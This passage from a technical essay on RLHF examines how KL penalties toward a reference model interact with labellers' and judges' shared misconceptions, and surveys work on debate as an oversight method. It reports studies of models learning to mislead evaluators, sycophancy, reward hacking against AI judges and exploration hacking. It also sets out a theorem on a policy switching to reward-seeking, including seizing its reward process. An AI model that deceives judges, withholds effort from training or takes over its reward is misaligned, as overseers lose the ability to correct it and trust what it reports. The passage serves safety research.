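A policy that always says "no" has a divergence of log(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats, from this reference. A large enough penalty can prevent training from reaching that policy. Moya and colleagues show that, with rewards between 0 and 1 and an idealised form of training, a policy that starts at the reference never moves more than (1 − *p*)/β nats from it, where *p* is its average reward at the start. Here *p* is 0.05, so at a β of 0.5 the limit is 1.9 nats.

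Divergences add up over independent questions, so telling the truth on 100 questions like this one produces a divergence of 300 nats. If each question has its own reward, the rewards add up too, and the balance between reward and penalty on each question stays the same. But a long answer often gets a single score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that the reward model's score usually comes at the end of the output, while the penalty accrues at every token (a word or part of a word).

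Suppose an answer contains ten independent claims like the one about the Great Wall, and its score is the share of them that are true. Each true claim then adds 0.1 to the reward instead of 1, but moves the policy just as far from the reference. At a β of 0.1, the best policy gets each claim right only 12.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% for a single question of the same kind. Developers who want truthful long answers may therefore need a lower β than tests on short questions suggest, or a separate reward for each claim.

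The figure of 300 nats assumes that the reference treats every answer as if a new labeller had written it. It might instead have learned that 5% of labellers are experts who get all 100 questions right. It would then assign a probability of 0.05 to the whole run of true answers, and the total penalty for the run would be 3.0 nats. After the first few true answers in a conversation, such a reference assigns high probability to further true answers, so they add little to the penalty. A real reference probably lies between these extremes. The penalty shrinks in this way only when the questions share a context, because in separate conversations the reference has no earlier answers to condition on.

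### Labellers' opinions as a prior

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the formula for the best policy as an application of Bayes' theorem. The reference is the prior (the probabilities before any evidence), exp(*r(y)*/β) is the evidence, and training approximates the updated probabilities. In the Great Wall example, the prior odds are 18 to 1 against the truth, so the reward has to supply evidence stronger than 18 to 1 for the truth to make it more likely than not.

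Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, suggest making this correspondence explicit by setting the reward to the logarithm of a human judge's estimated probability that the output has some desired property. If the property is truth and β is 1, the judge has to be about 95% sure that the wall is invisible before the policy gives "no" a higher probability than "yes". If the judge is only 90% sure, the policy still favors "yes", as the reference does, even though the judge is right.

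The training objective contains only the reference's probabilities and the reward, not the policy's own knowledge. A person who worked out the width of the wall and the distance to the Moon would update on that evidence, and their starting opinion would soon stop mattering. The anchored policy may have done the same working internally, but that knowledge affects its answer only by helping it recognise which answer will earn the reward. If the reward doesn't depend on the truth, the knowledge has no effect on the answer.

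### Why the penalty falls hardest on what labellers do not know

If a reference predicts labellers perfectly, always telling the truth on a question costs −log *s* nats, where *s* is the share of labellers who would give the true answer. The cost is small for common knowledge and rises steeply for truths that few people know. The last two columns below show how often the best policy tells the truth if it earns 1 and every other answer earns 0:

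| Labellers who give the true answer | Cost of always telling the truth (nats) | Truthful at β = 0.5 | Truthful at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 99.3% | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 0.7 | 88.1% | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 3.0 | 28.0% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.7% | 95.7% |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | Under 0.001% | 2.2% |

The KL penalty does little harm to a policy that can give only the true answers its labellers could give. As the policy becomes more capable, a growing share of the true answers it adds are ones that hardly any labeller would give. The penalty is largest on these answers, which are also the ones people would most want from a stronger model.

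The last row shows that a reward between 0 and 1 can raise the odds of one answer over another by at most a factor of exp(1/β), which is 7.4 at a β of 0.5 and about 22,000 at 0.1. Hubinger and colleagues recommend bounded rewards because this limit keeps the policy from moving too far from the original model. But the limit applies equally to a discovery and to a trick that fools the judge. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that a policy with a KL penalty can never produce an output to which the reference gives a probability of zero. Language models rarely give exactly zero to any output, although they can come close.

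Shapira and colleagues used the same formula to study *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, and found a related effect. The change in how often a model agrees is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of agreement under the original model. If the original model is confident of the facts, *p* is close to 0 and training hardly changes its behaviour, even if the reward favours agreement. This protection matters because rewards often favour agreement. When Shapira and colleagues used publicly available reward models to score agreeing and correcting replies to users' mistakes, agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

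A small reward advantage for the truth also changes the policy less when the reference is more confident in a popular error. If the reference gives the truth a probability of *s*, the policy's probability of the truth rises by about *s*(1 − *s*) times the difference in reward, divided by β. The factor *s*(1 − *s*) is 0.24 when *s* is 0.40 and about 0.05 when *s* is 0.05, so the same difference in reward raises the probability of the truth about five times as much in the first case.

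### Ignorant, mistaken and knowledgeable references

A reference can also fail to favour the truth without predicting a false belief. It may not have learned the answer, or it may have learned the answer but give it only some of the time, for reasons the developer may be unable to find. The table compares a reference of each kind. The last two rows assume a reward of 1 for the truth and 0 for anything else, with a β of 0.5.

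| | Human-belief predictor | Ignorant reference | Knowledgeable reference of uncertain honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| False answer | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| "Not sure" | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Cost of always telling the truth (nats) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Cost of always giving the false answer (nats) | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| Extra reward the truth needs to overtake the falsehood | 2.89β | None | 0.22β |
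| Policy tells the truth | 28% | 28% | 83% |
| Policy gives the false answer | 68% | 4% | 14% |

The KL penalty for stating the truth is the same with the human-belief predictor as with the ignorant reference, and under this reward the two produce equally truthful policies. When the policy doesn't state the truth, it mostly says that it isn't sure if trained with the ignorant reference, and mostly repeats the misconception if trained with the human-belief predictor. If truth and falsehood earn the same reward, the policy is equally likely to state either with the ignorant reference, but 18 times as likely to state the falsehood as the truth with the human-belief predictor.

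An ignorant reference is also easier to work around than a human-belief predictor. Suppose the developer requires a yes-or-no answer, and each reference keeps its previous odds between "yes" and "no". The ignorant reference now gives each answer a probability of one half, and the KL divergence from it of a policy that always tells the truth falls to 0.7 nats. For the human-belief predictor, the divergence falls only from 3.0 to 2.9 nats, because almost all of it came from the probability placed on the false answer. A penalty for wrong answers also works better with the ignorant reference. With the three-way reward of 1, 0 and −1, a policy anchored to it would give the false answer only 0.5% of the time, against 23% for one anchored to the human-belief predictor. An ignorant reference is clearly better for a developer who would rather have no answer than a wrong one.

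The knowledgeable reference leads to the most truthful policy in this example, but whether a developer should want it depends on why it gives false answers. It may be switching between reporting the truth and predicting labellers, in which case a modest reward for truth is enough to make the policy favour the truth. But a model that knows the truth can also have learned to give false answers in the situations where they are rewarded. The average of 0.50 could come from a probability of answering falsely that is near zero in most conversations and near one when the listener can't check. A policy that deceived people in just those conversations would then incur almost no penalty.

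An ignorant reference gives no such help. To deceive someone reliably, a policy must distinguish the true answer from false ones and give a false one, and a reference that can't tell them apart can't make the chosen falsehood more likely than the truth. Over 100 independent questions, always giving the false answer incurs a KL penalty of 300 nats under the ignorant reference and 69 under the knowledgeable one. Under the human-belief predictor, the penalty is only about 11 nats if the falsehoods are popular, but it would be large for falsehoods that few people believe.

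### What the anchor still gives

A KL penalty discourages outputs that no human would produce, even if the reference reproduces false human beliefs. Suppose the reward model gives full marks to a meaningless string of characters, and the reference gives such strings a probability of one in a billion. At a β of 0.1, the best policy produces them about twice in 100,000 answers. This protection depends only on the labellers not writing gibberish, so it holds even if they are wrong about the Great Wall.

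The effect of the KL penalty depends on how well the reference model rules out things people would not say. Hubinger and colleagues point out that training on human text minimises KL(people || model). This forces the model to give a reasonable probability to everything people say, but doesn't stop it from giving some probability to things nobody would say. If the reference model allows outputs that no person would produce, the KL penalty allows the stronger policy to produce them too.

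Cohen and colleagues show that a policy can be close to a good imitation of a person without being close to the person. Suppose a trusted person would never take a certain action, but the model that predicts them gives it a probability of one in a thousand because it can't rule the action out. A policy identical to the predictor has a KL penalty of zero, but its KL divergence from the person is infinite because it sometimes takes that action. A capable policy may be able to exploit this difference between the predictor and the person.

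People also write false excuses, misleading advertisements and fraudulent emails, and a model trained on their text can predict those too. Labellers who write careful answers for a developer presumably lie less than people on the internet, so fine-tuning on their answers should make lies less likely, but it won't eliminate them. A familiar kind of lie may therefore add only a few nats to a policy's KL penalty, and one that most labellers already believe adds almost nothing, so the penalty discourages forms of manipulation that humans don't use much more than it discourages ordinary dishonesty.

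Commenters on a blog version of Korbak and colleagues' paper, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, disagreed about how much this protection is worth. One considered staying close to the original distribution "more of a hack" and wanted developers to measure what they care about and optimise that. He valued the penalty mainly because it keeps the policy exploring and slows it down enough for the reward model to keep up. Another doubted that people would ever give good feedback on a task like telling the truth about complex matters, in which case staying close to existing data would be an important guard against exploiting the feedback's flaws.

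For factual questions, the second argument works only where the existing data is more accurate than the feedback. If the same population writes the answers and judges the results, the data and the feedback contain the same misconceptions. But slowing the policy down doesn't require a truthful reference, or even a fixed one. Developers can periodically replace the reference with the latest policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that the best policy after *k* rounds of this is the same as the best policy after one round with β divided by *k*.

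In the Great Wall example, with a β of 0.5 and a reward of 1 for the truth, the policy would tell the truth 28% of the time after one round, 74% after two and 96% after three. Each round weakens both the labellers' misconception and the protection against strange outputs. If every answer earns the same reward, replacing the reference changes nothing and the policy still repeats the misconception 90% of the time. In experiments, replacing the reference and lowering β had the same effect on the learned reward, as the theory predicts. But replacing the reference led to significantly higher true reward than lowering β did. The theory of the best policy cannot explain this difference, so the path training takes evidently matters too.

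### Experiments on the choice of reference

Researchers have compared references mostly by the quality of a chatbot's answers. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes DPO experiments on two 7-billion-parameter language models. Both did best when the reference was a stronger model instead of their own fine-tuned version, but the stronger model had to be suitable. A reference that helped the first model did not improve the second, which did best with a reference ten times its size. The best β was 0.01 or 0.02 when the reference was the model's own fine-tuned version, and larger when it was a strong, suitable model. This fits the formula, since a policy has more to gain from staying close to a reference that already gives good answers.

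*Pre-DPO* (2025) used a reference model that had already been trained on preference data. This reference led to better results than the usual one on AlpacaEval 2, an automated comparison of chatbots' answers, and worked best when it had been trained on the same preferences the policy was about to see. This could be a drawback for truthfulness. If the people who supplied the preferences share a misconception, a reference that has learned it would increase the penalty for telling the truth. Neither of these studies measured this effect.

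The closest experiment on honesty is in Cundy and Gleave (2025), *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They trained models with a higher reward for undetected lies than for honest answers. When the lie detector missed a substantial share of the lies, a stronger KL penalty toward a supervised reference model produced more truthful policies. They recommend strong regularisation toward a trusted, honest reference.

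This result supports using an anchor for honesty, because the reference held the policy back from lies that earned more reward. But Cundy and Gleave varied the strength of the penalty but not the honesty of the reference. The lies also contradicted information in the prompt, which was as available to the reference as to the policy. The experiment therefore resembles anchoring to a mostly honest reference that has the relevant information. It does not show what happens when the policy has correct information about something the reference's labellers get wrong.

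The reference is usually also the policy's starting point, which can affect honesty by itself. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models on logic puzzles that ask whether a statement follows from given rules. Answering that it follows earned a reward *b* even without a valid proof, while answering that it doesn't earned *r* only with a justification that a program could verify. When the statement didn't follow, the model could therefore get *b* for certain by claiming that it did, or answer honestly and try to get *r*. If its justifications were valid with probability *p*, honest answers earned *pr* on average.

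When *pr* was greater than *b* at the start of a run, the model never ended up bluffing most of the time. On the harder puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov chose rewards that made bluffing earn the original model slightly more reward than honesty, and after 160 training steps it gave the honest answer at most 47% of the time. When they first gave the model practice that raised *p* from 0.66 to 0.77, it remained at least 67% honest in all three runs with the same rewards. On easier puzzles, where some models did collapse into bluffing, a probe fitted before training could still read the truth from their activations.

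Starting from a policy that predicts labellers causes a similar problem when few labellers know the answer, because the policy rarely produces the true answer. The algorithm in these experiments samples eight answers to each prompt and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. If the starting policy has a 5% chance of telling the truth, about a third of its groups contain at least one true answer. If the chance is one in a thousand, fewer than one group in a hundred does, and the other groups contain no true answer to reinforce, even with β at zero. To separate this effect from the anchor's, an experiment would have to keep the starting policy and the judge the same, change only the reference, and measure truthfulness on questions that most labellers get wrong. None of the experiments described here did this.

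## When the reward comes from judges who share the labellers' beliefs

The judges often come from the same population as the labellers, so the reward may not correct a misconception that the reference model repeats. For InstructGPT, the same pool of contractors wrote the example answers and ranked the model's outputs. If most of a pool believes that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, the reference model is likely to say that it is, and the judges then reward that answer.

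### Shared mistakes and separate ones

Suppose the judges give a reward of 1 for "yes" and 0 for anything else. At a β of 0.5, the best policy answers "yes" 98.5% of the time, up from 90% under the reference, and gives the true answer only 0.7% of the time. Lowering β made the policy more truthful when the judge was truthful, but here it makes the policy less truthful, because the judges reward the answer the reference already favours. At a β of 0.1, the policy gives the true answer fewer than three times in a million. Raising β moves the policy back towards the reference, which gives the true answer 5% of the time, so no choice of β can raise the rate above 5%.

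Even when the judges disagree, with 90% rewarding "yes", 5% "no" and 5% "not sure", the policy says "yes" 98.0% of the time at a β of 0.5.

An anchor can hold a policy back from a judge's mistake only if the reference doesn't make the same mistake. The table shows how often the best policy tells the truth at a β of 0.5, if the reference gives its favoured answer a probability of 0.90 and each alternative 0.05:

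| | Judge rewards the truth | Judge rewards the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Reference favours the truth | 98.5% | 68.2% |
| Reference favours the falsehood | 28.0% | 0.7% |

Suppose the reference and the judge are each wrong on 10% of questions. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong on 1% of questions and they disagree on 18%. If they make the same mistakes, both are wrong on 10% and they never disagree. The policy tells the truth between 88% and 89% of the time in either case, so shared mistakes don't make it less truthful on average, but they do make its errors harder to find. A developer can look into the questions on which the reference and the judge disagree, but when the two share their mistakes, there is no disagreement to help identify the questions that the policy almost always gets wrong.

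Replacing human judges with AI models may not help. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that shared weights, data and training processes may make AI systems' outputs more correlated than people's. In the extreme case, a model judges its own answers. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that when a model has no correct answer to compare with, its verdicts do not reliably track correctness, and that training on them makes answers more convincing but not more correct.

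A reward based on checkable outcomes avoids the problem, because whether a program runs or a forecast comes true doesn't depend on what the labellers believe. Lowering β then makes the policy more truthful again. But someone still has to choose the check, and an easy check can miss some kinds of error too.

### Learning to convince the judge

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training from human feedback (RLHF) teaches models to convince people of wrong answers. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. One version of the reward imitated people's judgements of such arguments, and another imitated the preferences of people who compare chatbots on a public website. In the second, the model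 wrote programs and earned a reward for passing the two easiest tests, which imitated evaluators in a pilot study who mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

The researchers then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program to judge outputs from before and after training. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The models were hardly more accurate after training, but people approved of their outputs more often and accepted more of the wrong ones:

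| Reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitated judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Imitated chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers. They also wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, accuracy rose and the models misled people far less often.

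Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later disputed this evidence in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the code cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model was never given the story, so it could score arguments only on how plausible they sounded. With a newer model, the full stories and room to reason step by step, training on chatbot preferences raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy fell back to about chance. Restoring the missing text in the original setup, with nothing else changed, would have been a cleaner comparison.

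The critics reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, they found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, which is a less severe fault. They also accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but their result casts doubt on the size of the effect Wen and colleagues measured. It suggests that a policy will often convince a judge with the truth when both can find it. When judges share a misconception, the policy loses this incentive to tell the truth even if it has all the facts, because the truth then earns less reward.

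More recent work found the same general pattern with an AI judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google Gemini model to solve competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker, fixed model judged the solutions without seeing the correct answers. The trained model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The researchers then added a critic that argued against each solution, a simple form of debate.

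### Why honest arguments might win

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a judge decides which one wins the reward. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute, since each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

In a debate about the Great Wall, the honest side can split the question into how wide the wall is, how far away the Moon is, and how fine a detail the eye can make out. The other side has to dispute at least one of these, and the judge then needs to settle only that one. In longer debates, the debaters can keep splitting the disputed part until they reach something a person can check. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, compare this to a game of Go.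 A game follows only one path through the possible moves, but between strong players its result is still evidence of who had the better position.

In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. The policy's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when a program checked the final answers. With the critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. This matters more in practice than the higher peak, because a developer who doesn't have the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

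However, this worked only after the experimenters limited the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that training by debate will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the debaters. The word limit also stops a critic from fully explaining an honest objection.

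### Debaters anchored to human belief

Another possible restriction is a KL penalty toward a human-belief predictor, which would lower a debater's reward for arguments that people are unlikely to make. This would keep unfamiliar forms of manipulation rare, just as a KL penalty limits gibberish that fools a reward model.

The penalty treats a true argument in the same way, so an honest debater will rarely use a proof that no labeller would have thought of. Long arguments are at a further disadvantage because the penalty adds up across steps. Five steps that each have a probability of 1% under the reference incur a total penalty of 23 nats, while a trick that needs only one such step incurs 4.6.

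The penalty on an honest debater also depends on how the debaters get their positions. If a developer assigns them, the prompt can specify which side the reference model should argue, so the penalty applies only to unusual arguments. If a debater chooses its own answer, the penalty also applies to an unpopular conclusion. In the Great Wall example at a β of 0.1, the policy would choose the truth more often than the misconception only if defending the truth won at least 29 percentage points more often.

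The anchor protects much less against manipulation that people already use. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) wrote debates about detective stories in which one side argued for the real culprit and the other for an innocent suspect. They rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early claim that influenced how the later evidence was seen. Among 369 human judges, these changes moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points toward the manipulated side, whether or not that side was right. No single technique had a statistically significant effect, so the experiment can't show which one caused the shift. The researchers also kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less influence.

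A model of human text is already likely to produce such arguments. If a tenth of the reference's arguments use these techniques, and each use raises the chance of winning by 8.6 percentage points, the best policy at a β of 0.1 will use them in about a fifth of its arguments. An anchored debate might therefore consist mostly of familiar arguments and tricks, and include few unusual truths.

### How much human error debate can tolerate

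Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, worked out what would have to be true for debate to make a system safe. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the research with false results. They assume that a few wrong answers cannot cause a disaster, and that debate training continues while the agent is in use.

Training must reach an approximate *global equilibrium*, in which neither debater could gain much by switching to any other strategy, and the debate's rules must let honest answers win at that equilibrium. They consider the main threat to reaching it to be *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward so that training never reinforces it, and write that nobody yet knows how to rule this out. One idea is to train one debater further while the other stays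 fixed. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, that suggests the fixed debater hadn't been holding back good arguments.

Debaters trained with a KL penalty avoid arguments that are improbable under the model they are anchored to, even when those arguments would win. Their equilibrium therefore differs from the one in which the debate rules make honesty the best strategy. A proof that honesty wins without the penalty would have to be extended to cover this case.

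Debate can fail even with good play if a debater wins with an *obfuscated argument*, one whose flaw neither side can find with a reasonable amount of computation. To prevent this, Buhl and colleagues rely on a protocol from *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras. One debater breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the other assigns a probability to each. The protocol requires that small changes in those probabilities not alter the final verdict.

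Buhl and colleagues expect the judges' random errors to average out over training, but they need a limit on systematic error, both for the human judges and for the model that simulates them during training. Trial debates on mathematics could measure human error against known answers, although the results might not apply to questions that nobody can check. Buhl and colleagues restrict the agent to questions about AI research, where they expect less bias, but still consider good human judgement one of the hardest parts of the argument to secure.

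*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the same institute, proposes a debate rule for when we don't know which questions people get wrong. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may overrule the human answers to any set of questions making up at most ε of the distribution. If both have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive errors on any such set.

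If Alice's argument that the Great Wall is visible depends on a common mistake about eyesight, Bob can overrule that mistake. But he can also overrule correct answers that a true argument needs. A commenter pointed out that the questions relevant to a single problem may be such a tiny fraction of all questions that Bob could overrule every one of them, and Alice could never win. Another asked how anyone could measure ε for questions without known answers. One reply was to compare people's answers with those of larger, more expert teams. Another was to raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress, then lower it slightly. That gives a practical setting but doesn't show that it is safe.

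Another difficulty is that the judges' error rate depends on which questions they are asked. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but a debater who wants to win with a popular falsehood will steer the debate toward those questions. If half of the final questions in debates came from that 1%, the judges would be wrong on at least half of the final questions. A limit on the judges' error therefore has to hold for whatever questions trained debaters learn to ask, not just for everyday ones.

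### Changing a judge's mind

There is good reason to expect that debate could correct some shared misconceptions, because judges can learn during a debate, whereas existing labels don't change. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of their 507 human participants began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. They chose between two specific claims, read a debate between two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

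Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single model argued for an assigned answer, accuracy didn't improve. Combining the verdicts of several people who had read a debate, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. This supports the idea in UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda on human supervision, that weighting judges by confidence and pooling their answers might reduce systematic error.

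We can estimate what such gains would do for the policy in the Great Wall example. Suppose that the judges' accuracy on this question matches those averages, that a correct verdict rewards the truth and an incorrect one rewards the misconception, and that "not sure" is not allowed. At a β of 0.1, the best policy would behave as follows:

| Source of the reward | Correct verdicts | Policy tells the truth |
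|---|---|---|
| Individual judges before a debate | 41.3% | 1% |
| Individual judges after a debate | 57.6% | 20% |
| Confidence-weighted vote after a debate | 65.3% | 54% |

So persuading a small majority of judges may not be enough when the reference model still assigns the misconception a higher probability than the truth. The developer would also have to lower β or use a reference model that assigns the truth a higher probability.

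AI judges benefited less reliably from debate. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but other models showed no significant gain and some became less accurate. When the experimenters instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to begin with a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after the debate. It may have kept to the false belief partly because it was following the instruction, so this is weak evidence about beliefs learned in training.

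Discussion between similar judges could increase their shared errors. In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges in a correct minority switched to the wrong answer 16.5% of the time, while judges in an incorrect minority switched to the right one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models with different assigned personalities, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Using a mix of judges may therefore reduce shared errors, though the experiment can't separate the effects of model and personality.

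Debate can also fail because the evidence is hard to present. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges chose the wrong answer 161 times out of 953. Most of their errors in debates came from poor arguments on the correct side, usually a bad choice of quotations. Earlier successes with simple forms of assistance may overstate the benefit. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed some of them and concluded that the human evaluators had probably improved the results because they knew things the models didn't. This advantage shrinks as models improve.

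Finally, the reply applies only if the judge who gives the reward takes in the arguments. If a developer trains a reward model once on verdicts people gave without seeing a debate, then uses it in place of those people, the model will reproduce their original opinions, and its rewards will again amount to a fixed set of labels.

### Correcting for what a judge believes

A developer could take the judge's mistaken belief into account when interpreting the reward, without correcting the belief. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, illustrate this with an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes rewarded the hand because they thought it was holding the ball, when it was only in front of the ball. A developer who knows what they believed can treat the reward as evidence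 that they value grasping, and reward real grasps from then on.

Lang and Forré describe behaviour by its *features*, such as whether the hand has grasped the ball. For each feature, they distinguish its actual strength from the strength that the evaluator believes it has:

- value of the behaviour = the sum over features of (actual strength × how much the person values the feature)
- the person's feedback = the sum over features of (believed strength × how much the person values the feature)

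In the robot example, the believed strength of "grasped" is 1 and the feedback is 1, so the person values a grasp at 1. The actual strength is 0, so the behaviour was worth 0. If the developer knows the person's beliefs and has enough feedback, they can work out the person's values and apply them to what really happened.

If the evaluator always believes that two features occur together, the feedback reveals only their combined value, so their separate values remain ambiguous. This ambiguity disappears when the evaluator's beliefs about different observations vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly. They show that a looser model can work if it can represent all the values and feedback that fit the true one, and they suggest adapting large pretrained models for this. Their work is theoretical,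 and they don't test the approach on a real system.

In the Great Wall example, the developer would reason that the judges value true answers and reward "yes" because they believe it is true. The corrected reward would go to "no". This method requires the judges' beliefs as an input, which a human-belief predictor could supply, even though it makes a poor anchor.

But to apply the correction, the developer also needs to know what is true. For the robot hand, they can check in a simulator whether it is holding the ball. For a question beyond human knowledge, they would need something like a direct translator, which they already lacked. And if the belief model wrongly attributes a misconception to a judge who is right, the correction will turn a good reward into a bad one.

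Developers also can't tell from the verdicts whether judges value truth or only agreement with themselves, because the answers a judge believes to be true are the same ones the judge agrees with. Developers could try to separate the two by asking hypothetical questions, such as which answer the judge would want if the wall turned out to be invisible.

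## How far a policy can move while staying close to its reference

A KL penalty can't correct beliefs that labellers and judges share. Developers also rely on it for the more basic purpose of keeping a policy from behaving in ways that no person would, but Cohen and colleagues found that it can fail at this too when the reference only predicts what people do. A policy can change its behaviour completely with a KL divergence of 10 or 20 nats if the new behaviour follows a simple pattern, whereas correcting a hundred unrelated misconceptions can take hundreds of nats. The same penalty can therefore be too weak to prevent bad behaviour but strong enough to prevent those corrections.

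### Close to the predictor, far from the person

A policy can match a predictor of a trusted person exactly and still be infinitely far from the person, because KL divergence doesn't obey the *triangle inequality*, the rule by which two towns that are each within a mile of a third are at most two miles apart. Cohen and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the person is also very close to the predictor. If the predictor gives a probability of 5% to an action that the person never takes, for example, and the policy copies the predictor, the divergences are:

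| | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| Policy from predictor | 0 |
| Person from predictor | 0.05 |
| Policy from person | Infinite |

So neither an accurate predictor nor a small KL penalty guarantees that the policy is close to the person.

The infinite value makes this example look worse than it is, because it would still be infinite if the policy took the action only one time in a million. The paper's main theorem is more worrying, because it describes a policy that abandons the person's behaviour altogether.

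### Switching to a simple pattern

The theorem is about an idealised predictor that treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the person's behaviour. It gives each program that is *n* bits long a starting weight of 2^−*n*, so simpler explanations get more weight, and then updates the weights by Bayes' theorem as data comes in. No computer can run this method, called *Solomonoff induction*, but it is a standard way to formalise very careful and open-minded prediction.

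The proof shows that such a predictor must leave some probability on reward-seeking behaviour, even if the person would never behave that way:

1. Take any program that might explain the person's behaviour, and choose a simple event that has never happened before.
2. Write a second program that behaves exactly like the original until the event happens, and from then on does whatever earns a near-maximal reward.
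3. The second program is longer by some number of bits, Δ. These bits describe the event, the reward, a search for rewarding actions and a number that sets how much reward to aim for.
4. Until the event happens, both programs make the same predictions, so no data can favour one over the other. The second program keeps at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original.
5. The same holds for every program, so when the event happens, the predictor gives the reward-seeking behaviour a probability of at least 2^−Δ.

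A policy that switches to this behaviour after the event therefore has a KL divergence of at most Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats, from the predictor. If Δ were 30, for example, the predictor would give the switch a probability of at least about one in a billion, and the divergence would be at most 21 nats. The second program also predicts everything the policy does after the switch, so the bound stays the same however long the policy goes on seeking reward.

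The policy can also imitate the reference until a suitable event occurs. Imitation uses none of its allowance, so the whole amount remains for the switch.

Whether the switch would be dangerous depends on the reward. Cohen and colleagues assume that the reward is imperfect and that a policy could get close to the maximum reward only by doing something unacceptable, such as taking control of the process that sets its reward. The theorem shows only that if such a strategy exists and the policy can find it, a KL limit may not prevent the policy from using it.

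Cohen and colleagues also considered a limit on total variation distance, which compares probabilities directly, but this would be worse than a KL limit. Under it, the only actions that become more likely are ones that maximise the faulty reward, even when the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted person. With that same reference, a KL limit rules out any action the person would never take. The KL limit's weakness therefore comes from using a predictor as the reference, and Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator instead.

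### Why more data helps so slowly

More data about people makes the predictor more accurate, but the amount of data doesn't appear in the bound, so the added accuracy doesn't by itself let a developer relax the limit. The amount of data matters only because, after a long record, most of the events that are easy to describe have already happened, and a policy has to wait for one that takes more bits to specify.

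This effect is extremely weak. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, even the logarithm of the logarithm of the amount of data. The event in their proof is reaching a given time step, which is unprecedented the first time it happens. Some enormous numbers have short descriptions, such as "ten to the power of a hundred", so however long the record is, there is always an easily described time step that has not yet been reached.

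That number may be far larger than any real agent will ever reach, so the proof doesn't guarantee that a particular agent will get its opportunity. Cohen and colleagues give self-driving cars as a more practical comparison, because they keep encountering road conditions that are missing from their enormous datasets.

### The silent teacher

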